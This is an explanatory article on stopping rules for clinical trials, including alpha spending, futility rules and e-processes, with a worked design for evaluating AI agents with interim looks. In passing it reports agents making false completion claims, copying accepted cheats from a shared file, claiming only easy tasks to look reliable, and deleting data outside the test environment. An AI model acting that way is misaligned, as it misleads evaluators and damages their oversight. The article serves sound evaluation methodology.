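Researchers who check a clinical trial repeatedly and stop as soon as the results look convincing are more likely to accept a wrong result, as is an overseer who lets an agent resubmit its work until it passes. Statisticians can calculate how much the repeated looks raise the error rate and set stopping boundaries that keep it within a chosen limit. Most trials use a few planned looks. A newer approach allows any number of looks at any time but usually needs more data.

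### How repeated looks inflate error

Suppose a trial compares a treatment with a placebo, and the treatment does nothing. Researchers check the results five times, each time another fifth of the patients have finished, and declare an effect if the p-value is ever below 5%. The chance of falsely declaring an effect is 5% at any single check, but about 14% over all five.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out these probabilities in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969):

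| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

If each of the five looks used different patients, a useless treatment would have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of passing the 5% test at least once. The actual chance is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so a weak result at one look will probably still be weak at the next. But the chance grows with every look, and with no limit on patients or looks, a useless treatment is certain to pass eventually.

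### The arithmetic of accumulating data

At look *k*, let Zₖ be the difference between the two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its chance error). If the treatment has no effect, Zₖ approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Statisticians measure information as 1 divided by the squared standard error. When the outcome is a measurement such as blood pressure, information grows in proportion to the number of patients, so the information fraction tₖ is the number of patients so far divided by the planned total. When the outcome is survival, information depends mostly on the number of deaths, so a trial can enrol all its patients and still have little information.

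The quantity Bₖ = Zₖ√tₖ simplifies the calculations. The change in *B* from one look to the next comes only from the new data, so it is independent of the earlier data. This is the *independent-increments* property. The change has variance tₖ − tₖ₋₁ and mean θ(tₖ − tₖ₋₁), where θ is the expected value of *Z* at the study's planned end. If the treatment has no effect, θ is zero.

A computer can therefore work through the looks in order. It starts with the distribution of *B* at the first look and removes the studies that cross the boundary. It then adds a random change to the rest, removes those that cross at the second look, and repeats this for each later look. With a boundary of 1.96 and two equally spaced looks, 5% of studies of a useless treatment cross at the first look and another 3.3% at the second, which gives the 8% in the table. To design a study, the statistician raises the boundary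 until the total equals alpha.

### Constant and falling boundaries

Many sets of boundaries give the same total error. Pocock (1977) proposed the same boundary at every look. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) proposed a very high boundary at first that falls as data accumulate. With five equally spaced looks and a two-sided alpha of 5%, meaning that error in either direction counts, the boundaries are:

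| Information fraction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | O'Brien–Fleming as a p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary corresponds to a p-value of 0.016 at every analysis. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is a constant 2.04 for *B* = *Z*√*t*, where *Z* is the standardized test statistic and *t* is the fraction of the planned information collected so far, so the boundary for *Z* is 2.04/√*t*.

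The choice between O'Brien and Fleming's rule and Pocock's matters most at the final analysis. A study that finishes with a *Z* of 2.2 (p = 0.028) succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but fails under Pocock's. Researchers dislike explaining that failure, because the same result would have been significant in an ordinary single analysis.

Pocock's rule also needs a larger maximum sample size than O'Brien and Fleming's. Suppose a study with only one analysis would need 1,000 patients for 90% power. Tables in Jennison and Turnbull's textbook, *Group Sequential Methods with Applications to Clinical Trials* (1999), imply that with five looks, the maximum is about 1,207 patients for Pocock's rule and 1,026 for O'Brien and Fleming's. If the treatment works as well as planned, the average number used is about 685 for Pocock's rule and 750 for O'Brien and Fleming's. But a study of a useless treatment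 usually runs to the maximum, so it needs more patients under Pocock's rule.

Another option is to require a *Z* of about 3 at every interim look, as Haybittle and Peto separately proposed in the 1970s. The threshold for the final test can then stay close to 1.96.

*From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trial can have the right overall error rate and still stop too readily at the start. Many Bayesian trials stop when the probability that the treatment works, given the data and a starting assumption, passes a fixed threshold. The researchers applied such a rule to the design of a real trial of hydrocortisone for preventing septic shock, with two interim looks. If the drug did nothing, the trial would stop for success at the first look 1.03% of the time, compared with 0.01% under an O'Brien–Fleming-type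 rule. In a review the paper cites, about 61% of published group-sequential trials used O'Brien–Fleming-type rules.

In a version with four interim looks and 368 patients, He and colleagues raised the threshold from 99.2% to 99.82% for the first two looks and lowered it to 98.8% for the later looks. Power rose from 80% to 83% at about the same overall error rate. When the drug worked, the average number of patients rose from 242 to 256, because fewer studies stopped very early.

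### Spending alpha over time

The boundaries in the table assume a known number of equally spaced looks. In practice, committees meet when their members are free, and patients don't arrive on schedule. Lan and DeMets (1983) therefore proposed fixing an alpha-spending function in advance instead of a timetable. The function gives how much alpha a study may have used by information fraction *t*, rising from zero to the full alpha at *t* = 1. At each look, the statistician sets the boundary so that the chance of crossing it for the first time at that look equals the alpha that has become available since the previous one.

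The O'Brien–Fleming-type function comes from imagining that researchers watch *B* continuously and stop if it reaches a fixed height *c*. With a useless treatment, *B* has no tendency to rise or fall. After reaching *c*, it is equally likely to be above or below *c* at any later time. The chance of having reached *c* by time *t* is therefore twice the chance of being above *c* at time *t*, which is 2[1 − Φ(c/√t)]. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. This must equal α at *t* = 1, so *c* is z_{α/2}, the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. The function is then

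α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t).

For a Pocock-type rule, Lan and DeMets chose a curve that closely imitates the spending of a constant boundary:

α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

At *t* = 1 the logarithm is ln *e* = 1, so the study has spent all its alpha. The curve is steepest at the beginning because a constant boundary allows many early crossings.

Each formula covers error in one direction. For a two-sided test at 5%, statisticians apply it separately to each direction with α = 0.025. Together, the two directions spend:

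| Information fraction | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.08% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 0.76% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

With equally spaced looks, the first column gives boundaries of 4.88, 3.36, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03, close to the originals. If the first look happens at 30% of the information instead of 20%, its boundary is 3.93 instead of 4.88, and the later boundaries account for the false-positive probability already used. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, accepts this kind of flexibility. Its draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) gives the example of a look that moves slightly to fit a committee's meeting dates.

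The results must not influence the timing of the looks. Suppose *Z* is 2.6 at the third look, just below the boundary of 2.68, and the committee decides to look again next week because the result is so close. The boundary calculation assumes that every look would have happened whatever the data showed. If the committee adds looks only after near misses, a study whose results are high by chance has extra opportunities to cross a boundary, and the calculation doesn't account for them. To calculate the information fraction, researchers also need a planned total that doesn't depend on the results.

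### Stopping because success is unlikely

A trial can also stop for futility, when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues. Many researchers judge this by conditional power, the chance of success at the end given the data so far. If success requires a final *Z* above *c*, conditional power is

1 − Φ([c − B(t) − θ(1 − t)]/√(1 − t)).

The formula adds the change expected from the remaining data to the current *B* and compares the sum with the target. The answer depends heavily on the assumed effect. Suppose a study with 90% power and a final threshold of 1.96 has reached a *Z* of 0.5 halfway through. It still has a 51% chance of success if the treatment works as well as planned, but only a 4% chance if the current trend continues. A committee that stops the study because of the 4% figure may be abandoning a good treatment after a poor start.

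Stopping for futility can't increase false claims of benefit, since no one claims a benefit from a study stopped this way. It lowers power, because some of the stopped studies would have gone on to show a benefit. Statisticians can recover part of that loss by lowering the boundary for benefit, but then the committee must follow the futility rule. If it continues a study that should have stopped under the rule, the rate of false claims can exceed alpha. ICH generally recommends nonbinding rules, which don't change the benefit boundary, because a committee may have good reasons to continue, such as results on safety or other outcomes.

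Stopping a trial for harm usually requires less evidence than stopping it for benefit. At the first of five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires a *Z* of 4.56 to declare that a treatment saves lives. Few committees would wait for a *Z* of −4.56 before stopping a treatment that seemed to kill patients, so a trial's plan might use −2.5 or even −2 for harm. This makes the trial more likely to stop because a safe treatment looks harmful by chance, but it doesn't increase the chance of approving a useless one. The right boundary for harm depends on how bad it would be to abandon a safe treatment compared with continuing a harmful one.

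Even a convincing early benefit may not be enough reason to stop a trial. ICH points out that a shorter trial provides less evidence about side effects and particular groups of patients. Vaccine trials and trials of long-term treatments may therefore need a minimum size or duration regardless of the interim results.

### Who sees the interim results

Most large trials give the interim results to an independent data monitoring committee, typically of doctors and statisticians who have no other role in the trial and no stake in its outcome. The committee recommends whether to continue. Everyone else, including the company paying for the trial, does not know which group is doing better.

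Knowing the interim results can change the trial itself. ICH gives the example of investigators who hear about a small early effect and take it as proof that the treatment doesn't work. They may recruit fewer patients, and those already enrolled may stop taking the drug or leave. No later analysis can reliably correct for that. Even a change in the planned sample size can reveal the results to someone who knows the rule behind it, so ICH suggests using rules that allow only a few possible sizes and keeping the details in a confidential document.

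The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial shows how a committee can use a boundary without treating it as an automatic stopping rule. The trial assigned 3,837 people with a recent heart attack to the drug propranolol or a placebo, and counted deaths from any cause. Its monitoring board planned seven looks at the data with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. From the second look to the fifth, *Z* stayed between about 2.2 and 2.4, which would have been significant in a single analysis. It remained below the boundary, which fell from 3.86 to 2.44 over those looks, and the trial continued.

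At the sixth look, in October 1981, *Z* was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. The board also considered the drug's safety and whether the remaining data were likely to change the conclusion, and the trial stopped about nine months early. In the published results, 7.2% of patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% on placebo.

A rule to stop when *Z* reached 1.96 would have ended the trial about two years sooner. The conclusion about whether the drug worked would have been right, but the estimated size of the effect would probably have been wrong. *Z* is roughly proportional to the estimated effect times the square root of the number of deaths, so if *Z* stays level while deaths triple, the estimated effect falls by about 42%.

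### Exaggerated effects after early stopping

A study stops early for benefit only if its results so far are unusually good. Luck usually accounts for some of that success, so the estimated effect tends to be too large, even when the treatment works and the stopping boundary controls the error rate perfectly.

Suppose many studies use the five-look O'Brien–Fleming boundaries with 90% power, and the treatment works exactly as well as planned. The boundary calculations above then give:

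| Information fraction at the end | Share of studies | Average estimate, as a multiple of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | More than 3 |
| 40% | 12% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 34% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 28% | 0.97 |
| 100% | 25% | 0.65 |

The studies that stop early overstate the effect by 24% on average, while those that run to the end understate it by 35% because the studies with the best results have already stopped. The plain average of all the estimates is 9% too high, but the errors cancel when each estimate is weighted by its study's information.

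*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 others on the same 63 questions. The relative risk, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early. If the other trials found a 20% reduction in risk, the early-stopped trials would find a reduction of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and was not clearly different in trials with a formal stopping rule.

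Critics, including Goodman, Berry and Wittes, and Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, objected in letters to the same journal that the comparison itself exaggerates the problem. For example, the early-stopped and completed studies in the invented set above measure the same true effect, yet their average estimates differ by a factor of almost two. Leaving early-stopped trials out of a combined analysis would replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

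That objection applies fully only to completed trials that could have stopped early. A trial with no interim looks has no such downward bias, so it makes a fair comparison. The disagreement also partly reflects two different uses of the evidence. Someone combining all the trials of a treatment should include the early-stopped ones. A doctor who has only one trial, which stopped after 60 deaths, should expect the true effect to be smaller than the reported one. That doctor may never see a larger trial if the early result persuades everyone that the question is settled.

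Adjusted estimates help with part of this. One method finds the true effect at which the design's average estimate would equal the observed one. If the design tends to overstate effects of that size, the adjusted estimate is lower than the observed one. Another method finds the effect that would give a 50% chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, usually counting an earlier crossing of the stopping boundary as more extreme than a later one. ICH asks researchers to plan such an adjustment and also to adjust the confidence interval.

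These methods mainly correct the average over all the ways a study might have ended, so they leave some exaggeration in the results of studies that ended early. Under the second method, a study that crosses the stopping boundary at its first look gets no adjustment, because the design could not yet have affected the result.

### What regulators currently ask for

ICH's draft guidance asks researchers to specify the number and timing of interim analyses and the stopping rules before a trial begins. They must also control the chance of a false claim of benefit, limit bias in the estimated effect and restrict access to interim results. The draft doesn't prescribe a particular boundary or spending function. According to the draft, a carefully planned early-stopping rule with an independent committee adds little uncertainty, unlike designs that change several features of a trial at once.

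The E20 guideline is not yet in force. ICH endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025, five and a half years after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its own guidance, according to *ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance* (2025). The FDA's notice of the draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is marked "Not for implementation". E20 was not among the guidelines that ICH adopted or reported progress on at its June 2026 assembly, according to Eglovitch's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (2026). Existing regional guidance, including the FDA's, remains valid until ICH agrees on a final version.

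*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies broadly welcomed the draft guideline but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one. According to the draft, the extra justification is needed because ordinary methods can fail badly when a design adapts. If researchers change a trial's size in response to the estimated effect and then analyse it as if they had not, the false-positive rate can more than double.

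### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-process lets researchers check their results after every observation without fixing the sample size in advance. It is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each toss, stakes 40% of the current money on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies the money by 1.4 and tails by 0.6. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money, and a large gain is evidence that the coin is not fair.

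| Tosses | Heads | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1.00 |
| 10 | 8 | $5.31 |
| 20 | 15 | $12.10 |
| 21 | 16 | $16.94 |
| 22 | 17 | $23.71 |

*Ville's inequality* says that if the coin is fair, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $20 would have expected money above the original $1, which is impossible with a fair coin. In general, a study can reject the null hypothesis when its money reaches 1/α, and the probability of ever rejecting a true null hypothesis this way is at most α. The gambler in the table could stop at toss 22 and reject the fair coin at the 5% level, without having decided beforehand how many tosses to make.

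*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), which applies the method to agents, gives the formal definitions. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The gambler's money is a test martingale: it starts at 1, never goes negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected next value equal to its current value. An e-process is any non-negative sequence that never exceeds some test martingale. This broader class is useful when the null hypothesis covers several possibilities, such as every coin that lands heads at most half the time.

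The gambler can change the stake after each toss, as long as the decision uses only past tosses. The best stake depends on the coin's true bias. If it lands heads 70% of the time, betting 40% of the money on heads makes the money grow fastest in the long run. Each head then multiplies the money by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each tail by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the money equals the probability of the observed tosses under a 70% coin divided by their probability under a fair one. Sadhuka and colleagues prove more generally that, when the alternative is true, the logarithm of such a ratio grows faster on average than that of any other e-process.

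A poorly chosen stake can waste the evidence. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a gambler who keeps staking 40% of their current money on heads will slowly lose money, even though the coin is biased.

The same idea gives an estimate that researchers can update continuously. They can imagine a separate gambler betting against each possible probability of heads. At any moment, the estimate is the set of probabilities whose gamblers have never reached $20. There is at least a 95% chance that the true probability never leaves this set. Statisticians call the series of sets a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval guarantees a 95% chance of containing the true probability only at one time chosen in advance.

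After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the ordinary interval runs from about 50.4% to 69.6%. If each gambler spreads the original dollar evenly over all possible biases, the range of biases not rejected runs from about 44% to 75%. Only the ordinary interval excludes a fair coin. The gambler betting against the fair coin would have only $0.91.

### What unlimited looks cost

The number of extra patients an e-process needs depends on how well researchers can predict the effect. The study that would need 1,000 patients with a single analysis could instead use an e-process tuned to the planned effect. For 2.5% error in one direction, the money must reach $40. If researchers look continuously and the prediction is right, 90% power requires a maximum of about 1,350 patients, compared with 1,207 for Pocock and 1,026 for O'Brien and Fleming. On average, the study would use about 650 patients, slightly fewer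 than with Pocock's five looks.

However, this e-process does not tend to grow on a logarithmic scale if the true effect is only half the planned one. Researchers can protect against this by spreading the bet over a range of effects, but that requires more data. If a coin keeps landing heads exactly 60% of the time, the z-statistic in an ordinary test first reaches 1.96 after about 96 tosses. The gambler who spreads the dollar evenly needs about 280 tosses to reach $20. Concentrating the bet on small biases would reduce that number.

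*Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) compares planned looks with methods for continuous monitoring in online experiments. It finds that even a very simple planned rule, which divides alpha equally among the looks, tends to do better when there are 20 looks or fewer. With five looks and an overall level of 5%, this rule requires a p-value of 1% at each look. Pocock's boundary allows 1.6% because it accounts for the overlap between looks, but the simpler rule doesn't need any assumption about how results at different looks are related.

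For more frequent looks, Bax and colleagues suggest requiring the result to be significant several times. If a study has *d* looks and needs significance at *r* of them, the p-values at those *r* looks need only be below α*r*/*d*. Requiring significance at 5% of the looks therefore gives a threshold of α/20, whether researchers look daily or after every observation. They must still fix the planned length of the study or use a stricter version of the rule that allows for an unknown length.

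E-processes are most useful when researchers can't plan the interim looks or the total amount of data in advance. They also let researchers extend an inconclusive study. A group-sequential trial that reaches its planned end has spent all of its alpha, so its researchers can't add another 200 patients because the result was close and test again at the usual level. With an e-process they can, just as a gambler who started with $1 and has reached $12 can keep betting. If the coin is fair, the chance that the original $1 ever grows to $20 is still no more than 5%.

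## Planning an agent evaluation with interim looks

Group-sequential boundaries suit an evaluation that runs one agent on many tasks to answer one question about it. Each task takes the place of a patient in a medical trial. Several practical problems of medical trials disappear because the evaluators choose the order of the tasks, can keep the agent unchanged and often learn the outcome soon after a run ends. Stopping early also saves money. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *EarlyEval* that one pass through the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 with three leading models in June 2026. Paying people to check outcomes would add to that.

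### The endpoint and the hypotheses

Evaluators first choose an endpoint, the quantity that will decide the result. It could be verified success (the share of all tasks in which the agent reached the required outcome) or the share of the agent's completion claims that are false. Verified success is more useful for choosing an agent, and the share of false claims is more useful for deciding how much to trust its reports.

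An agent can keep its false share low by claiming completion only on easy tasks. If it claims only the 10 easiest tasks out of 100 and is right every time, its false share is zero, but it does little work. Evaluators who use this endpoint should therefore also report verified success and the number of tasks that ended without a claim. They will also need more tasks than claims, because some tasks produce no claim. At the invented batch's rate of 86 claims per 100 tasks, reaching 320 claims takes about 372 tasks.

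Some outcomes can't be checked with a database lookup. If an agent changes a website to hold visitors' attention for longer, even a live experiment gives only noisy evidence of whether the change worked. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, give each of an agent's decisions two e-values, one measuring the evidence that the decision was right and the other that it was wrong. From these they calculate bounds on how many decisions were right, which hold even if each decision depended on earlier results. The bounds will be wide if the experiments are inconclusive, so a database lookup is a better endpoint wherever it can determine the outcome.

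The null hypothesis should describe an agent the evaluators would refuse, and the alternative one they would gladly accept. In the design below, the null hypothesis is that 10% or more of completion claims are false, and the alternative is that 5% are. The one-sided alpha is 0.025, so an agent that should fail has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Evaluators need to calculate the boundaries only for an agent with exactly 10% false claims, because a higher share makes passing less likely.

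### Task order, looks and access

Tasks must come in random order. If the easy ones come first, the early results will look too good and may end the evaluation too soon. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can shuffle tasks but does not by default. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) have evaluators draw the whole order once, before the evaluation starts, from a recorded random seed, so that anyone can confirm that nobody rearranged the tasks.

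Agents often work on many tasks at once, so runs may not finish in the random order set for the tasks. The first 80 runs to finish will tend to be short, and short runs may come from easy tasks. An interim look after 80 claims should therefore use the first 80 in the random order, even if that means waiting for a slow run.

Random order doesn't make the tasks representative. If they come from a fixed benchmark, the result applies to that benchmark. A company that wants to know about its own refund requests should sample from those.

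The evaluators also set the maximum number of claims, the looks and the spending function before the first run. The agent's developers should see no results until the end, since they could use the first 160 to fix the prompt for the rest. A script or one independent person can compare the count with the boundary and tell everyone else only whether to continue. The agent shouldn't see earlier results either. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied accepted cheats from a shared file, and an agent that keeps notes between tasks could copy them from its notes.

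### A design with 320 claims

The example allows up to 320 verified claims, each from a different task. A claim counts as verified once the evaluators have found it to be true or false. They look at the results after 80, 160, 240 and 320 verified claims. The O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function allows a cumulative alpha of about 0.000007, 0.0015, 0.0097 and 0.025 at those looks.

Because the results are counts, the evaluators can calculate the boundaries exactly from the binomial distribution. If 10% of claims are false, the chance that the first 80 are all true is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.0002. That is roughly 30 times the alpha available at the first look, so even a perfect record can't end the evaluation then. The usual normal approximation would set the boundary at a false share of −4.5%, which is impossible.

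At the second look, the chance of five or fewer false claims among 160 is 0.0009, which is within the 0.0015 allowed. The chance of six or fewer is 0.0028, which is too high. The agent therefore passes at this look if it has made at most five false claims.

The calculation for the third look must leave out evaluations that have already stopped. The chance of at least six false claims among the first 160 and at most 13 among the first 240 is 0.0074. Adding the 0.0009 already spent gives 0.0083, which is below 0.0097, but a limit of 14 would bring the total to 0.0157. The same method gives a limit of 21 at the last look. The total is then 0.0234, compared with 0.0352 for a limit of 22.

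| Claims verified | Cumulative alpha allowed | Agent passes with at most | Cumulative alpha used | Chance of having passed if 5% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.000007 | Cannot pass yet | 0 | 0% |
| 160 | 0.0015 | 5 false claims | 0.0009 | 18% |
| 240 | 0.0097 | 13 false claims | 0.0083 | 69% |
| 320 | 0.025 | 21 false claims | 0.0234 | 92% |

RDocumentation's *gsBinomialExact* page describes a free function that calculates the power, type I error and expected sample size of such a design.

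How often an agent passes, and how many claims the evaluators verify on average, depends on its true false share:

| True false share | Chance of passing | Average claims verified |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 319 |
| 7.5% | 32% | 308 |
| 5% | 92% | 250 |
| 3% | Over 99.9% | 189 |

A test with a single look at 320 claims would have the same limit of 21 and also about 92% power. The interim looks therefore save 70 claims on average for an agent at 5%, with almost no loss of power. The loss is so small partly because the limits must be whole numbers, which leaves the single-look test with some unused alpha.

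A Pocock-type function would let an agent pass at the first look with at most one false claim. An agent with a 5% false-claim rate would pass at that look about 9% of the time.

If between 5% and 10% of an agent's claims are false, its test result depends heavily on luck. Advani's tau2-bench agents would fall in this range, since an estimated 7% of their claims were false. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that at least 10% of an agent's claims are false.

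The 7.5% row also shows the effect of a poor verifier, which no stopping boundary can correct. If the verifier misses a quarter of false claims, an agent with 10% false claims appears to have 7.5%, and its chance of passing rises from 2.3% to 32%.

### Stopping for futility or harm

An agent with 22 false claims can no longer pass, so the evaluators can stop then without changing the result. They could also stop at the second look if 16 or more of the 160 claims are false. An agent with a false-claim rate of 5% would reach that count only 0.7% of the time, and in those cases it would usually have failed anyway, so this rule lowers the power by less than 0.1 percentage points. An agent with a 10% rate would reach it 54% of the time, and the rule on its own would cut the average number of claims verified for that agent from 319 to about 233.

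This futility rule is nonbinding, so it leaves the limits for passing unchanged. *Applying the default group sequential design*, a guide to the same software, illustrates how cautious this is. In its default design, the chance of a false success is 0.025 if researchers ignore the futility boundary and 0.0233 if they follow it.

A harm rule can make the first look useful. The evaluators might stop and investigate if 16 or more of the first 80 claims are false, which would happen about 0.5% of the time if the agent's true rate of false claims were 10%. They should do the same without waiting for a look if certain events happen even once, such as the agent deleting data outside the test environment.

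### Reporting an early stop

Suppose the evaluation stops at the second look with 5 false claims among 160. The observed share is 3.1%, and the upper limit of a one-sided 97.5% confidence interval is 7.1%. Adjusting for the interim looks by ranking earlier stops as more extreme does not change this limit, because the agent could not have passed at the first look.

As with other early stops, the result probably makes the agent look better than it is. If the true share is 5%, the observed share averages 2.6% in evaluations that stop at 160 claims, 4.6% in those that stop at 240 and 6.2% in those that continue to 320. The report should give the upper limit as much prominence as the observed share, and state the planned looks and the look at which the evaluation stopped. It should also count the runs that crashed, ended without a claim or had an outcome that nobody could establish, since leaving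 them out can change the result more than an extra look.

### Repeated runs of one task

The design assumes one claim per task, but evaluators often run each task several times because agents are inconsistent. An agent that misreads a task once may well misread it again, so runs of the same task are correlated. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. With *m* runs per task, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses this factor, the *design effect*, to calculate how much information its repeated runs carry.

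With five tasks, 20 runs per task, and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 runs provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of runs of one task provides no more information than 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent runs.

If the evaluators in the worked design collected their 320 claims by running 64 tasks five times each, the same correlation would mean the claims held only as much information as about 145 independent ones. Under a normal approximation, an agent with 10% false claims would then pass the final look, considered on its own, about 9% of the time instead of 2%.

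Correlations this high are common. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use. The correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 with web search on the easiest. These figures are for correct answers, so evaluators would need a pilot study to estimate the correlation for false claims.

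For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks is better than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which results vary about five times as much between tasks as within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Repeats are more useful if the question concerns only the tasks tested, because differences between tasks no longer add uncertainty.

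Repeated grading has the same weakness, because a model asked to judge the same item again mostly repeats its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged each benchmark item ten times, and the ten judgments provided only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

### Changing the agent, the tasks or the question

An evaluation measures a whole system, including the model, instructions, tools and time limit. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of a coding agent on four scientific tasks. About 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts occurred between repeated runs of the same configuration. Of the five settings they changed, the information given to the agent had the largest effect, ahead of the time limit and the size of the model,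 so a small edit to the instructions can matter as much as a new model.

Suppose the provider updates the model after 160 claims. If the old version's false-claim rate was 3%, it had a 65% chance of passing at the second look, but a pass would apply only to that version. If it didn't pass, continuing would mix the results of two agents. The evaluators should record exact versions and start again after a change, preferably with new tasks in case the developers have learned from the old ones.

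Adding tasks after seeing the results also invalidates the design. An agent that finishes with 22 false claims has failed by one. If the evaluators then add 80 claims and apply the single-look limit for 400, which is 28, the agent passes if it makes no more than six false claims in the new batch. An agent with a 10% false-claim rate has a 30% chance of doing so. Evaluators who may want to extend a study should plan a larger maximum or use an e-process from the start.

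Testing several agents raises the chance that a bad one passes. If exactly 10% of each agent's claims are false and the results of five agents are independent, the chance that at least one passes the worked design is about 11%. Dividing alpha equally, at 0.005 per agent, keeps this chance at or below 0.025 even if the results are related. The correction is just as necessary when a developer tests five versions of one agent and submits only the best.

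### Savings in published evaluations

Most applications published in 2026 test models that answer questions rather than agents that carry out tasks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM, 2026) uses Pocock boundaries. Its framework can stop an evaluation for a significant difference or for futility. It can also stop when two models are practically equivalent, when a score is precise enough or clearly above or below a threshold, or when more data would add little.

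In a replay of results from 206 models that interpret images and text, estimating a model's score to within 2.5 percentage points took about a fifth of the benchmark, and estimating it to within 1.5 points took about half. When two models differed by more than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the work, but differences below 1.2 points typically required the whole benchmark. When the test was whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one, stopping early saved 37% on average.

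Arviv and colleagues also report that their method distinguished 76% of model pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. This comparison favours their method because it could use up to 14,400 examples. They acknowledge that a fixed-size test has more power per example. They also do not correct for comparing many models.

Khosravi and Huo do make that correction, using e-processes so that people can check a leaderboard after every question. They simulated six equally good models and looked at the results 200 times. Ordinary methods with a nominal 5% error rate made at least one false statement about the ranking in 30–51% of simulations, compared with 1.6% for theirs. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, they determined which of 395 models belonged in the top three with 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of those models were far from the top three, and the same question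 took 31% with only the best twenty.

Pilditch reports the largest reductions, between 57% and 97% of 2,000 planned trials. The tool, from the UK AI Security Institute, stops testing when a Bayesian interval for the score is narrow enough or has nearly stopped shrinking. However, the full plan ran about 200 questions ten times each, so there was a lot of repetition to cut. A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one set of simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The tool is useful for describing performance with fewer trials, but it doesn't replace a boundary that controls the chance of passing a bad agent.

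Selecting informative questions may add little. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used older models' results to select such questions for a new model, but random selection worked better on some datasets.

The closest evidence on agents comes from *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026). Huang replayed completed benchmarks to see when a subset of the tasks would have given the same answer as the full set about which of two agents was better. The subset had to produce few wrong answers, keep a proportionate mix of task types and leave no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld met these conditions with 15% of its tasks, tau-bench with 25% and SWE-bench Verified with 90%. The smaller SWE-bench Lite did not meet them even with 95%.

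On SWE-bench Verified, the main obstacle was undecided comparisons rather than wrong answers. With 25% of the tasks, the error rate was already acceptable, but 94% of comparisons were undecided. A low error rate can therefore result simply from leaving the hard cases undecided, so Huang recommends reporting the undecided share as well.

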